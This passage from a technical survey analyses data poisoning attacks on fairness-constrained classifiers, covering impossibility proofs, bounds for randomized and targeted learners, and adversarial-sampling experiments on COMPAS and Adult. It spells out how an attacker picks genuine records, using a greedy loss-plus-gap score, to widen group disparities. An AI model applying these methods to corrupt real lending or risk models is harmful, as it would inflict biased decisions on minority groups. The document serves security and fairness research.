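A comparison only needs to cover the information that the learner uses. For example, a logistic regression that gives group and score one weight each, with no weight for their combination, depends only on the two-way tables. The 240-swap version of the attack leaves those tables unchanged, so it would have no effect on this model. To affect a learner that uses the combination of group, score and label, an attacker has to change the full table, and a check of that table can in principle detect that change.

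Feature comparisons can also miss attacks that change the features slightly. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) consider a company that publishes a sample of its real decisions as evidence of fairness. The company chooses the sample to make unfair decisions look fair, while keeping it as close as possible to the full data. In tests on COMPAS and Adult, a census income dataset, they found that the company could make the demographic parity gap look small without the detector noticing. They also prove a limit on how well the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is widely used, can recognise such a sample, even if the detector knows the true distribution. Their work concerns audits, but anyone inspecting training data faces the same difficulty.

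The bank can't tell from the training data alone whether the difference in repayment rates, 48% for high-scoring minority applicants against 60% for high-scoring majority applicants, is real. It needs trusted records of high-scoring minority applicants. To have an 80% chance of telling 48% from 60%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need about 180 of them. This group makes up one twentieth of all applicants, so a simple random sample would have to include about 3,600 people. Sampling the group deliberately would require far fewer records.

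Smaller cells are easier to attack and harder to check. If the true repayment rate is 60%, a sample of 500 honest records will show 240 or fewer repayments (48%) less than once in a million samples. In a cell of 50 people, the attacker needs only six swaps to lower the rate from 60% to 48%, and honest samples come out that low about 6% of the time. A learner that divides applicants by group, score, district and occupation has many cells of this size.

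Features such as income make the comparison harder still, because almost no two applicants have exactly the same value. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) study tests of whether two datasets have the same outcomes among people with the same features. They prove that if the features are continuous, a test that limits false alarms to 5% in every possible case detects a real difference at most 5% of the time, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proved a similar result for the related question of whether outcomes depend on group once features are taken into account.

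The loan table avoids this problem because its scores take only two values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) confirms that such tests are possible for discrete features. For continuous features, Lee and colleagues recommend adding assumptions, such as smoothness. For example, if people with nearly equal incomes repay at nearly equal rates, the bank can group them into income bands and compare the bands.

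An attacker who preserves the feature distribution makes part of the bank's task easier. When the features in the trusted and training data follow the same distribution, any difference in outcomes among similar people is also a difference between the two datasets as a whole. The bank can use standard tests to look for that difference without the extra assumptions, for instance by shuffling records between the datasets and checking whether the original split was unusual. The impossibility result becomes a serious obstacle when the trusted records come from a different mix of applicants, such as those at another branch or from an earlier year, and the bank has to correct for that first.

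## What any learner can and cannot guarantee

The bank in the loan example needed trusted records to tell whether its data about high-scoring minority applicants were real. Without them, it would need a learning algorithm that works well even on poisoned data. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that no algorithm can guarantee this in general, however much data it receives.

The proof uses Kearns and Li's method of induced distributions. The proof considers two populations that need different rules, and an attacker who can make the training data from both look identical. Any rule the learner picks is therefore wrong for one of the populations.

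### Two worlds that produce the same data

The proof for demographic parity needs only four inputs, which can stand for four types of loan applicant. In both worlds, type 1 applicants belong to the majority and repay, and type 2 applicants belong to the minority and default. Types 3 and 4 are rare, and the worlds differ only in who these applicants are. In World A, type 3 applicants are minority members who repay and type 4 applicants are majority members who default. In World B, types 3 and 4 are swapped.

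The learner must choose between two rules. Both approve type 1 and refuse type 2. Rule A also approves type 3 and refuses type 4, so it makes no mistakes in World A. Rule B approves type 4 and refuses type 3, so it makes no mistakes in World B.

With 10,000 records, a minority share P0 of 10% and a corruption rate α of 2%, the attack in World A works as follows:

1. Chance marks about 200 records.
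2. The attacker turns half of them into type 3 majority applicants who defaulted, and half into type 4 minority applicants who repaid. Such people exist only in World B.
3. About 100 genuine records of each rare type escape the marks, so the learner sees equal numbers of genuine and planted records for types 3 and 4.

In World B, the attacker plants the records that would be genuine in World A. The expected counts are:

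| Record | World A, clean | World B, clean | Either world, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, majority, repaid | 8,898 | 8,898 | 8,720 |
| Type 2, minority, defaulted | 898 | 898 | 880 |
| Type 3, minority, repaid | 102 | 0 | 100 |
| Type 3, majority, defaulted | 0 | 102 | 100 |
| Type 4, majority, defaulted | 102 | 0 | 100 |
| Type 4, minority, repaid | 0 | 102 | 100 |

Each rare type makes up α/(2(1−α)) of the population. Random marking removes a share α of them, leaving α/2, which is exactly the amount the attacker plants. The two poisoned distributions are therefore identical, so more data can't help a learner tell the worlds apart. A learner that always picks Rule A fails in World B, and one that tosses a coin fails half the time in each world. Every learner picks the wrong rule with probability at least one half in at least one of the two worlds.

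The poisoned data match across the two worlds but differ from the clean data: types 3 and 4 together rise from about 2% of the records to 4%. Unlike the attackers in the previous section, this attacker therefore changes the feature distribution. A bank with trusted data on features alone could see that it had too many applicants of these types. It still wouldn't know which ones to believe, because the clean feature distribution is also the same in both worlds.

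With trusted records that include groups and outcomes, the learner could identify the world from a single record of type 3 or 4. A random sample of about 150 trusted records would contain one with 95% probability. Konstantinov and Lampert assume that the learner has only one dataset, of unknown quality, and they point to small trusted datasets as a way around this limitation.

An attacker who chooses the marks could avoid the telltale increase by rewriting the groups and outcomes of half the rare records and leaving their features unchanged. In this simple extension of the example, a budget of 2% is enough even if the rare types make up 4% of the clean data, which would roughly double the harm described below. Konstantinov and Lampert's bounds also hold for this stronger attacker, but they don't settle whether larger bounds can be proved.

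### How large a gap the attacker can force

In World A, Rule A approves 10.2% of the minority and 98.9% of the majority, a demographic parity gap of 88.7 percentage points. Rule B approves none of the minority and all of the majority, a gap of 100 points. A learner that picks Rule B adds 11.3 points to the gap and makes 204 mistakes per 10,000 applicants instead of none.

In general, with probability at least one half, the learner's result is worse than that of the better rule by at least these amounts, where P1 is the majority's share:

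- **Error:** min{α/(1−α), 2·P0·P1}
- **Demographic parity gap:** min{α/(2·P0·P1·(1−α)), 1}

For α = 0.02 and P0 = 0.1, the forced error is 0.020 and the forced gap is 0.113. The forced error barely depends on the size of the minority, unless the minority is tiny, but the forced gap grows as the minority shrinks. At the same corruption rate, the gap is 4 percentage points when the groups are equal in size, 21 points when the minority is 5% of the population, and 52 points when it is 2%. When the minority is 1%, the better rule has almost no gap and the worse one has a gap of 100 points.

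A bank might notice the extra mistakes, so Konstantinov and Lampert also build a version in which the bank cannot detect the problem from accuracy. Types 3 and 4 now all repay in both worlds, and only their groups differ. Each rule wrongly refuses one of the two types, so both have an error rate of about 1%, the lowest that any rule in the class can achieve. But one rule refuses minority members and the other refuses majority members. By the theorem, the forced gap is at least α/(2·P0), which is 10 points here, and the construction gives 11.3.

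In this version, every planted record has a correct label and only its group annotation is false. The attack is therefore clean-label in the first two senses from the background section, and a defence that checks only labels can't rule it out.

For equal opportunity, the forced gap depends on P10, the proportion of the population who belong to the group with fewer favourable labels and have a favourable label themselves. The construction adds a fifth input, and the gap is at least α/(2(1−α)·P10), provided enough people have unfavourable labels and this value is below 1. When P10 is 5%, the gap is at least 20 points. The better rule in this example is perfect and has no equal opportunity gap, so the attacker creates the whole gap.

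That attack uses false labels. A version with correct labels and equal accuracy gives a slightly smaller gap, about 18 points if the other group's favourable cases make up 45% of the population. Konstantinov and Lampert think the reduction comes from their proof method and may not be a real limit on the attacker.

### What the impossibility result leaves open

The learner in these examples has only two rules to choose from. If it could also approve everyone, it could always remove the gap, though with a 10% error rate in World A. Konstantinov and Lampert therefore had to build a class without that option. They prove that no learner can guarantee a good result for every finite class of rules. It doesn't follow that an attacker could prevent a good result from a logistic regression trained on ordinary loan data.

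A less drastic compromise, approving both type 3 and type 4, would also help. In either world of the first example, this rule has an error rate of 1% and a parity gap only 1.1 points above the better rule's. In the equal opportunity example, it has no gap in either world. Much of the forced gap therefore comes from allowing only two rules.

The demographic parity example also starts from an extreme gap of 88.7 points, even under the better rule, because nearly all majority applicants repay and nearly all minority applicants default. The attacker makes this already large gap somewhat wider.

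Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that some learners come within a constant factor of these limits. One such learner uses the poisoned data to make a list of rules whose error is close to the lowest and another of rules whose gap is close to the smallest, then returns any rule on both lists. The attacker can distort each rule's measured error and gap by only a limited amount, so a rule that is good on both measures stays on both lists, and a rule that is bad on either is left off at least one.

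If one rule in the class has both the lowest error and the smallest parity gap, then with enough data, this learner's error exceeds that rule's by at most 6α, and its parity gap exceeds that rule's by at most 8α/(P0/3 + α). For small α, these limits grow in proportion to α and α/P0 respectively, as the lower bounds do.

However, the constants are large. For α = 2% and P0 = 10%, the upper limit on the extra gap is 3, but no gap can exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. It is informative only when α is below P0/21, or about 0.5% here. Even for much smaller α, the upper limit is about 43 times the lower one. The theory therefore establishes how the danger grows as groups get smaller, but the actual size of the danger could still fall anywhere in a wide range.

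### Rules that make some decisions at random

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues get a more optimistic result by letting the final rule make some decisions at random. For each rule in the original class, they add versions that ignore it with probability p and, when they do, approve the applicant with probability q. Both probabilities can differ between groups, so using the rule requires knowing each applicant's group.

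The analysis concerns how much accuracy a learner loses on real applicants when it must satisfy a fairness requirement exactly on the poisoned data. The loss is relative to the most accurate fair rule in the original class.

For demographic parity, the loss is at most 2α/(1−α), or about 4 percentage points when α is 2%. Suppose the best fair rule approves 50% of each group. In the earlier example with random marks and a 10% minority, the attacker could make the minority's approval rate look like 58.5%. The rule would then seem unfair, and the next fair-looking rule in a fixed class might be much less accurate. With a lottery, the learner can instead keep the original rule but refuse a random 14.5% of minority applicants, regardless of merit. This brings the apparent rate back to 50% and changes 0.7% of the bank's decisions.

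The attacker can move the minority's apparent rate by roughly α/P0, which is larger for a smaller group. But the correction affects only a share P0 of the population, so the total loss of accuracy is about α. The learner doesn't need to know the true rates. It searches the enlarged class for the most accurate rule that looks fair, and the proof shows that the class contains at least one good candidate.

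Equal opportunity is harder, because the learner can't always undo the distortion within the minority. Suppose a bank has 9,000 majority and 1,000 minority records, half of the people in each group repay, and some rule perfectly separates repayers from defaulters. An attacker with a budget of 1% turns the marked records into about 100 minority applicants who look like defaulters but carry the label "repaid". The perfect rule now seems to approve only 495 of 595 minority repayers, or 83%, compared with 100% of majority repayers.

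The learner can make the rates look equal by approving the minority's defaulters, which lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, or by refusing 17% of the majority's repayers, which lowers it more. Corrupting 1% of the data therefore lowers accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is of order √α and that no learner of this kind can do better, even if it randomizes.

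For equalised odds, the loss can be close to half of all decisions. If the minority's share is no larger than α, the attacker can plant a copy of every minority record with the opposite label. No rule can then distinguish minority repayers from minority defaulters, so any rule appears to approve both at the same rate in the poisoned data. Equalised odds then requires the learner to approve majority repayers and defaulters at the same rate too. If half of the majority would repay, the learner gets half of its majority decisions wrong. Even if each rate could differ by 10 points between the groups, it would get at least 40% of them wrong.

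They also analyse two requirements about what a decision or score means. Predictive parity requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in each group. Calibration requires, for example, that in each group, 60% of the people with a score of 60% repay.

| Requirement on the poisoned data | Worst-case loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Order of α |
| Calibration in each group | Order of α |
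| Equal opportunity | Order of √α |
| Equalised odds | Constant, however small α is |
| Predictive parity | Constant, however small α is |

The constant losses arise when the minority is as rare as the poison. Calibration is much safer if the learner may choose new score levels after the attack, because it can then correct the minority's scores without changing the majority's. Equalised odds and predictive parity force the learner to make its predictions worse for the majority too.

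These results bound accuracy and enforce fairness only on the poisoned data, so they don't overturn Konstantinov and Lampert's. In the lottery example, as in the earlier case of random refusals, the learner corrects a gap that doesn't exist and creates a real one, here of about 7 points. This still meets the theorem's guarantee because accuracy hardly changed.

The comparison also involves different assumptions. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues assume that the original class contains an exactly fair rule, but in the four-type example it doesn't. They describe Konstantinov and Lampert's earlier work as proving a constant loss of accuracy for learners restricted to the original class. Its theorems give a loss of order α, but the gap between groups can grow to a constant size when the minority is about as rare as the poison.

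### When the attacker can only add correctly labelled records

All the hard examples so far rely on false labels or false group annotations. An attacker who can only add correctly labelled records has much less influence on overall accuracy if the class contains a perfect rule.

As under p-tampering, the perfect rule fits all the planted records, so an ERM learner still returns a rule that fits all the clean data. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues put the error at order d/m, up to a logarithmic factor, where m is the number of clean records and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For straight-line rules with two features, d is 3, and a standard bound they use implies that about 27,000 clean records are enough for an error rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence, whatever correctly labelled records the attacker adds.

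This also limits what can happen to a group. The overall error e is an average of the minority's error e0 and the majority's error e1, weighted by their shares:

e = P0·e0 + P1·e1, so e0 ≤ e/P0.

If the overall error is 1%, at most 10% of a minority that makes up 10% of the population can receive wrong decisions. For a minority of 2% the limit is 50%, and for a minority of 1% it is 100%. By the same reasoning, the equal opportunity gap is at most e/P10. The demographic parity gap can differ from the gap in the true labels by at most e/P0, so even a perfect rule has the same gap as the true labels.

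Applying the learning bound to the minority alone gives a tighter limit. A rule that fits all the clean records also fits the clean minority records. For the same straight-line rules, about 1,900 clean minority records are enough to keep the minority's error at or below 10%, however small its share of the population. An attacker who could delete records would break this guarantee, as in the earlier example where the attacker removed every applicant of one type.

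To create a large gap by adding only correctly labelled records, the attacker therefore needs either a group with few clean records or a class of rules that can't fit the truth. The second condition is common in practice, and more data doesn't remove it.

For example, suppose a bank has 10,000 clean records and approves everyone whose income is above some cutoff. Everyone who earns more than 40,000 repays and everyone who earns less defaults. At exactly 40,000, there are 300 minority applicants, who all repay, and 250 majority applicants, who all default. No cutoff can separate these two groups. The learner sets the cutoff just below 40,000, because that causes 250 mistakes instead of 300.

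The attacker adds 60 genuine majority applicants who earned 40,000 and defaulted. The learner now counts 310 mistakes for the lower cutoff, so it moves the cutoff above 40,000. If another 300 minority applicants earn more than that and repay, the bank's approval rate for minority repayers falls from 100% to 50%, while all majority repayers still get loans. The attacker supplies 0.6% of the final data, and the bank's error rate on the clean records rises only from 2.5% to 3%.

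### Protecting one person is harder than protecting the average

A low overall error rate doesn't protect the individuals whom an attacker singles out. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers with two or more features, no learner can protect these individuals in every case.

The argument for three features again uses two worlds. The inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, and a straight cut divides the sphere into a cap and the rest. In the true world, the cap is positive, everything else is negative, and all the training points lie on the rim of the cap. To attack a target point on the rim, the attacker draws a second cap of the same size that touches the first only at that point, then adds correctly labelled negative points around the second rim. The data now fit two explanations equally well. Either the first cap is positive and everything else is negative, or the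 second cap is negative and everything else is positive. These explanations disagree about the target, so the learner gets it wrong half the time, however much clean data it has.

Every point on the rim is vulnerable, but an attacker must plant separate records for each one, so this attack doesn't affect a whole group at once.

Protection is possible when a clear margin separates positive and negative cases, as it may in real data. But the number of clean records needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. For a support vector machine, which picks the straight boundary with the widest margin, this can happen even when the attacker adds only one record.

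Other classes of rules are much safer. Suppose a bank's true rule approves people whose income, age and debts all lie within certain limits, which together form a box. The learner can return the smallest box that contains every approved training case. This box never extends beyond the true one, so its only mistakes are wrongful refusals. Adding correctly labelled cases can only enlarge it towards the true one, so every decision that changes becomes correct. An attacker who can only add such cases therefore cannot make the bank refuse someone it would otherwise have approved.

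Limiting the number of added records also helps. If the attacker can add at most t records, a learner can split the data into 10t + 1 blocks, train a rule on each and take a majority vote. The attacker can affect at most t blocks, so if the majority vote is wrong, most of the wrong votes come from rules trained on clean data. Up to logarithmic factors, d·t/ε records are enough to keep the share of vulnerable people below ε, and for some classes no learner can do this with substantially fewer.

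The same vote works even if the planted labels are false. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues conclude that requiring correct labels doesn't make the worst case fundamentally easier when the attacker's budget is limited. The requirement can still matter for particular classes and algorithms.

### Targeted poisoning when no rule is perfect

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who knows the target and can replace any share α of the training records with anything. If a perfect rule exists, the best achievable error is of order d·α. A deterministic learner, which always returns the same rule for the same data, can reach this rate.

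Deterministic learners do much worse when no rule is perfect. Suppose 10,000 past applicants look identical on paper and about half repaid. The bank approves the next such applicant if most of those 10,000 repaid. Without an attack, it is wrong half the time. The number who repaid is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows whether the target will repay can nearly always tip the majority the wrong way by replacing 100 records that share the target's outcome with genuine records that have the opposite outcome. After this attack on 1% of the data, the bank is wrong about the target roughly 98% of the time.

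Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for every deterministic learner, there is a population on which an attacker can make the learner's error at least twice that of the best rule.

The bank can reduce this error by choosing its rule at random. It could draw 101 of the 10,000 records at random and follow the majority among them. On average, only one of those records would be altered, and one record changes the outcome only when the vote is almost tied. The bank would then be wrong about the target roughly 58% of the time instead of 98%.

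Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, extend this idea to other classes of rules. Their learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's error on the data rises, so it mostly picks low-error rules. Altering a share α of the records changes any rule's measured error by at most α, so the probabilities shift only slightly. The random choice determines which rule the bank adopts, whereas Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues use randomness to decide individual cases.

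The learner's error exceeds that of the best rule by order √(d·α), up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can achieve a better rate. For d = 3 and α = 0.1%, √(d·α) is about 5.5%, while d·α, the rate when a perfect rule exists, is only 0.3%. More data don't remove the difference. A suitably designed learner keeps its guarantee even if the attacker sees its random choices in advance.

These figures omit constants, which are again large. The explicit upper bound of Chornomaz and colleagues is below 100% only when d·α is less than about four in a million. For α = 2% and d = 1, their lower bound on excess error is just 0.4%.

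All of these rates average over the whole population, so the mistakes could still fall mainly on one group. The earlier inequality limits the minority's error to the total error divided by P0, but the total now includes the mistakes of the best rule. If that rule is wrong about 5% of people and the minority makes up 10% of the population, the inequality allows a minority error rate of 50% even if the attacker changes no records.

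## Choosing and ordering genuine records

Many of the theoretical bounds describe worst cases, such as a class with only two rules or a specially built population. Experiments on real datasets better show what an attacker can do to an ordinary model. The attacker can choose which genuine records enter the training set, or leave the set alone and choose the order in which the training program reads it, and both attacks are clean-label in the strictest sense.

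### How adversarial sampling picks its records

Chang and colleagues start from a clean training set D_c of n records. The attacker adds a poison set D_p of εn records, all taken from a pool of genuine records. The attacker knows the clean data, the type of model, the training settings and the fairness constraint. Under this constraint, the equalised odds gap Δ, which is the larger of the two differences in error rates between groups, must be at most δ on the training data, including the poison.

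In the loan example, the attacker could work out by hand which records to swap, because the learner only counted repayments in four cells. A logistic regression offers no such shortcut. The attacker faces the usual two nested problems of data poisoning, with a fairness constraint added to the first:

- **Inner problem:** the learner finds the parameters θ̂ with the lowest average loss on D_c ∪ D_p, subject to Δ(θ̂, D_c ∪ D_p) ≤ δ.
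- **Outer problem:** the attacker chooses D_p so that θ̂ has the highest possible expected loss on the population.

The gap between groups comes in only through the learner's constraint.

Nobody can solve these problems exactly, because the attacker would have to train a new model for every possible poison set. Chang and colleagues make three approximations:

1. The attacker can't measure the loss on the whole population, so it uses the loss on the training records.
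2. A penalty replaces the constraint. The attacker adds λ times the gap to the loss, and a larger λ gives the gap more weight.
3. The gap that a poison set causes isn't a sum of contributions from its records, which makes it hard to score one record at a time. The attacker therefore imagines spending its whole budget on copies of a single record and calculates the gap that would result. The average of these imagined gaps stands in for the real one.

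In symbols, the third approximation is

Δ(θ, D_c ∪ D_p) ≈ (1/εn) · Σ Δ(θ, D_c ∪ {εn copies of (x, y)}),

where the sum runs over the records (x, y) in D_p. The attacker can now build the poison set step by step:

1. Start with a rough model.
2. Give every record in the pool a score of ε times its loss plus λ times its imagined gap.
3. Move the record with the highest score from the pool to the poison set.
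4. Adjust the model by one small step so that it fits the clean data and the new record slightly better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the poison set has εn records.

A record scores highly if the current model gets it badly wrong, or if copies of it would push the groups' error rates far apart. When λ is zero, the score depends only on the model's loss on the record, and the method is the same as an older attack on models without fairness constraints.

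Chang and colleagues tried step 4 with and without the fairness penalty when adjusting the model. Including the penalty was meant to imitate the learner more closely, but leaving it out did more damage. They suggest that the version with the penalty was hurt by a cruder measure of the gap, and that its model may not have settled near the real fair model. They prove that this version is close to optimal for the approximate problem if the loss and the gap are both convex. The proof doesn't show how far the approximations are from the original problem.

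### The COMPAS experiment

Chang and colleagues used 5,278 COMPAS records, with race as the protected attribute. A logistic regression trained on all of them is only 66.6% accurate, while always guessing the more common outcome is 53% accurate. The researchers thought they would learn little about poisoning from such a weak model, so they first trained another classifier on the whole dataset and separated out the 40% of records it fitted worst, which they call hard examples.

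The other 60% supplied a clean training set of 2,111 records, a test set of 528 and a small part of the attacker's pool. The pool held 2,639 records, including all 2,112 hard examples. Without the hard examples, logistic regression reached an accuracy of about 94%.

The attacker added poison equal to 10% of the clean data, or about 211 records, which makes α about 9%. Chang and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times with different random splits. For two of the fair models, they built the constraint into training, with δ set to 0.1 or 0.01. The third used the method of Hardt, Price and Srebro, which trains an ordinary model and then changes some of its predictions at random until the groups' error rates match exactly. The table gives the average equalised odds gap on the clean test data under the stronger version of the attack.

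| Records added | No constraint | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | Exact equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Random records from the pool | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Random hard examples | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Chosen for loss only | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Chosen for loss and gap | – | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Chosen for loss and gap, labels may be flipped | – | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

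On clean data, the constraint had cut the gap from 0.21 to 0.06 or 0.07. After the attack, the gap was 0.26 for the model without a constraint, 0.37 for the model trained to near-equal odds, and 0.53 for the model trained to exactly equal odds. A bank that checked its constrained model on the poisoned training data would still have found almost no gap.

The comparison with the unconstrained model isn't quite even, because that model was tested only against the attack that ignores the gap. Under that attack, the two strictest models ended up with gaps of 0.30 and 0.27, about as large as the unconstrained model's, though their gaps had started much smaller.

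The attack also lowered accuracy, and more in the constrained models. Test accuracy fell from 93.7% to 87.6% without a constraint, from 93.5% to 73.1% with δ = 0.01, and from 87.4% to 71.6% under exact equality. An operator with clean test data would notice losses of 16 to 20 points.

Random hard examples raised the strictest models' gaps only to 0.13 and 0.15, so most of the damage came from the attacker's choice of records. But the experiment probably made the attack look stronger than it would be in practice, because the clean data contained no hard examples, while they made up 80% of the pool. A real bank's training data would already contain many. The clean data and the pool therefore had different distributions, even though Chang and colleagues define adversarial sampling as drawing from a pool that comes from the same population as the clean data.

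The test set had no hard examples either, so if the poison helped a model with similar people, the test results would not show it.

### Why a fairness constraint can amplify poisoning

In an ordinary model, 211 poisoned records out of 2,322 have about 9% of the influence. Equalised odds instead compares the error rates of cells, each made up of the people in one group who have the same label. A small cell's error rate counts as much as a large one's.

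The smallest cell in the clean COMPAS data contains members of the smaller racial group with the positive label. It makes up 7.2% of the data, or about 152 records, and the strongest attack put most of its poison there. Suppose, to simplify, that it put all 211 records there, and that the model starts by getting every clean record right and every poisoned one wrong:

1. The smallest cell now has 363 records, and its error rate is 211/363, or 58%.
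2. The larger group has 671 records with the positive label, and the model gets all of them right. The gap on the training data is therefore 58 points.
3. To close the gap, the learner could start getting the poisoned records right. This is difficult, because they are positive cases that look negative.
4. Otherwise, it has to get about 390 of the larger group's 671 positive cases wrong, which costs 18 points of accuracy on the clean data.
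5. New applicants include no poison. The model makes almost no mistakes on the smaller group's positive cases but gets 58% of the larger group's wrong, so the real gap is about 0.58.

This rough calculation comes close to the gap of 0.53 and the 16-point accuracy loss that Chang and colleagues measured under exact equality. The model with δ = 0.01 classified about 20% of the poisoned records correctly, which may be why its gap was smaller. The unconstrained model classified almost none of them correctly.

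If a cell makes up a share c of the clean data, the attacker can make poison ε/(c + ε) of that cell. With ε = 1%, this is 12% for a cell the size of the one in COMPAS and 50% for a cell with 1% of the data. The theoretical bounds for equal opportunity also get worse as the relevant cell shrinks, but in this attack the labels and groups are true and the poisoned records are only unusual.

The selection loop favours the smallest cell because of the same arithmetic. If the model gets a record wrong, 211 copies of it raise the error rate by 58 points in the smallest cell, but only by about 25 points in any of the other three. Such a record therefore scores much higher if it belongs to the smallest cell.

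In this calculation, the larger group suffers nearly all the extra errors. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern on models trained with a fairness constraint, where the attack hurt the majority more, but the same poison hurt the minority more on the unconstrained model. An attacker who wants to harm a minority therefore can't count on a fairness constraint to help, and a wider gap between the groups doesn't by itself show which one was harmed.

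This attack is also easier to detect than the swaps in the loan example. If all the poison went into the smallest cell, that cell would grow from 7% to 16% of the training data. Comparing the training data with trusted records would reveal this growth, even if the comparison covered only groups and labels.

### Smaller effects in other experiments

The attacker needs a large enough supply of suitable records. On the Adult census data, Chang and colleagues used 15,385 clean records and sex as the protected attribute. Women with high incomes made up only 2.6% of the clean data. The pool the attacker drew from had enough of these women to add poison equal to 7.7% of the clean data, so an attacker allowed to add 10% ran out and had to take less useful records.

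The results were weaker. When the attacker chose records for both loss and gap, the test gap rose from 0.04 to 0.07 with δ = 0.01, and from 0.03 to 0.19 under exact equality. Choosing for loss alone worked better with δ = 0.01, raising the gap to 0.12. Accuracy fell by only about two or three points.

Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, repeated the sampling attack on COMPAS. They kept the original sizes of the clean, test and pool sets, but attacked a support vector machine and averaged over only five runs. The gap rose from 0.095 to 0.156 under exact equality and fell from 0.108 to 0.051 under the loosest constraint they tried, δ = 0.12. Accuracy dropped by 12 to 14 points in every case.

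These gaps are much smaller than the original ones, partly because the version of the attack that Van and colleagues describe is the weaker one, which includes the fairness penalty in step 4. In the original experiments, that version produced a gap of 0.25 under exact equality, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between runs. The type of model and the small number of runs may explain more of the difference.

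Van and colleagues also designed their own sampling attack. It measures how much a record would add to the gap given the poison already chosen, rather than using hypothetical copies of the record. The attacker can choose how to weight accuracy against the gap. With all the weight on the gap, the attack roughly doubled it, from 0.082 to 0.185 for δ = 0.05 and from 0.095 to 0.190 under exact equality. The gap became smaller than on clean data when all the weight was on accuracy.

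Their attack did little when the model enforced demographic parity instead of equalised odds. With δ = 0.1, the demographic parity gap was 0.169 before the attack and 0.168 after. The large effects of adversarial sampling therefore come from models that try to equalise error rates, and there is only weak evidence that it can defeat other kinds of constraint.

### Attackers who can also change labels or features

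In the COMPAS experiment, being able to flip labels hardly helped the attacker. With δ = 0.01, the gap was 0.39 with flipping and 0.37 without it. Under exact equality, it was 0.55 with flipping and 0.53 without it. Both differences are much smaller than the variation between runs.

The likely reason is the large supply of hard examples. A positive case that looks negative affects training much like a negative case with a flipped label, so an attacker who has hundreds of such positive cases gains little from flipping labels. The results on Adult fit this explanation. Its pool contained fewer useful records, and the largest gap that any sampling attack produced under exact equality was 0.19, compared with 0.34 when the attacker could flip labels. Even flipping the labels of randomly chosen records produced a gap of 0.24. Requiring genuine labels therefore offers more protection when unusual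 records are scarce.

In the tests by Van and colleagues, too, flipping labels added almost nothing to the effect of choosing records, but changing features added more. Their third attack flips one yes-or-no feature in each candidate record and leaves the label unchanged. With δ = 0.1, it raised the equalised odds gap from 0.103 to 0.200 and lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 90.6%. Their sampling attack produced a gap of 0.148 and an accuracy of 84.7%, so changing features biased the model more and was harder to notice.

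Other attacks on fairness give up genuine records altogether:

- Solans and colleagues gradually move the features of their label-flipped records in whatever direction most increases the disparity. Poison that they designed against a logistic regression also worked on support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests.
- Mehrabi and colleagues have a second attack besides the one that plants points next to chosen people. It moves the features of the poisoned records so that group membership becomes a better predictor of which side of the decision boundary a person falls on. On three datasets, it damaged fairness more than any other attack they tried, including one that used the objective of Solans and colleagues.
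- Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, propose the Proportional Fairness Attack. It copies the records of real people whose predictions don't fit the pattern "approve one group and refuse the other", and sets their labels so that they do. For a logistic regression on COMPAS, it raised the equalised odds gap by 0.77 and lowered accuracy by 28 points.

The last result required as much poison as clean data, so α was 50%, compared with 9% in the experiments by Chang and colleagues. It is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker with a small share of the data could do. A loss of 28 points would also be easy to notice, and Chan and Tong tested only models without fairness constraints.

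Researchers have also extended these attacks beyond classifiers. In *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ge, 2026), the attacker registers fake users and chooses both their recorded gender and the items they interact with.

### Training on the same records in a different order

An attacker may be able to widen the gap without adding, removing or altering any record. A neural network usually learns from small batches of records, and the training program adjusts the network's weights slightly after each batch. The program normally shuffles the records before each full pass through the data, called an epoch.

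Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of this shuffling in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. They asked why the same network, trained on the same data, can be much fairer in one run than in another. Their main task was to predict which of 195,665 people in California earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained a small network with one hidden layer for 300 epochs on 70% of the records.

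The network's initial weights and the order of the records both vary at random between such runs. To separate their effects, Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 networks with different initial weights but the same sequence of shuffles, and 50 with the same initial weights but different shuffles. They measured the average of the two equalised odds differences after every epoch from 100 to 300, by which point accuracy had settled.

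The gap rose and fell almost in step across the 50 runs when the order was fixed, with an average correlation of 0.94 between pairs of runs. The correlation was only 0.04 when the initial weights were fixed and the order varied. The results were similar for a second census task and for photographs of celebrities. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, weakened this pattern somewhat. When each unit had a 30% chance of being switched off, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.13.

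The gap kept fluctuating with more training, even in one run extended to 3,000 epochs. Small groups seem to be the reason, because the network's predictions for them are less certain and a few batches can change them. High-earning women were the smallest cell in this dataset, and the share of them whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice as large as in any other cell.

The most recent batches had the most effect on the gap between groups. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 networks from different stages of different runs and trained them all on the same final sequence of batches. Within one epoch, or 1,070 batches, the networks had nearly the same gap. When the sequence came from the end of an epoch that had produced an unusually unfair network, the others became similarly unfair.

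### Choosing what comes last

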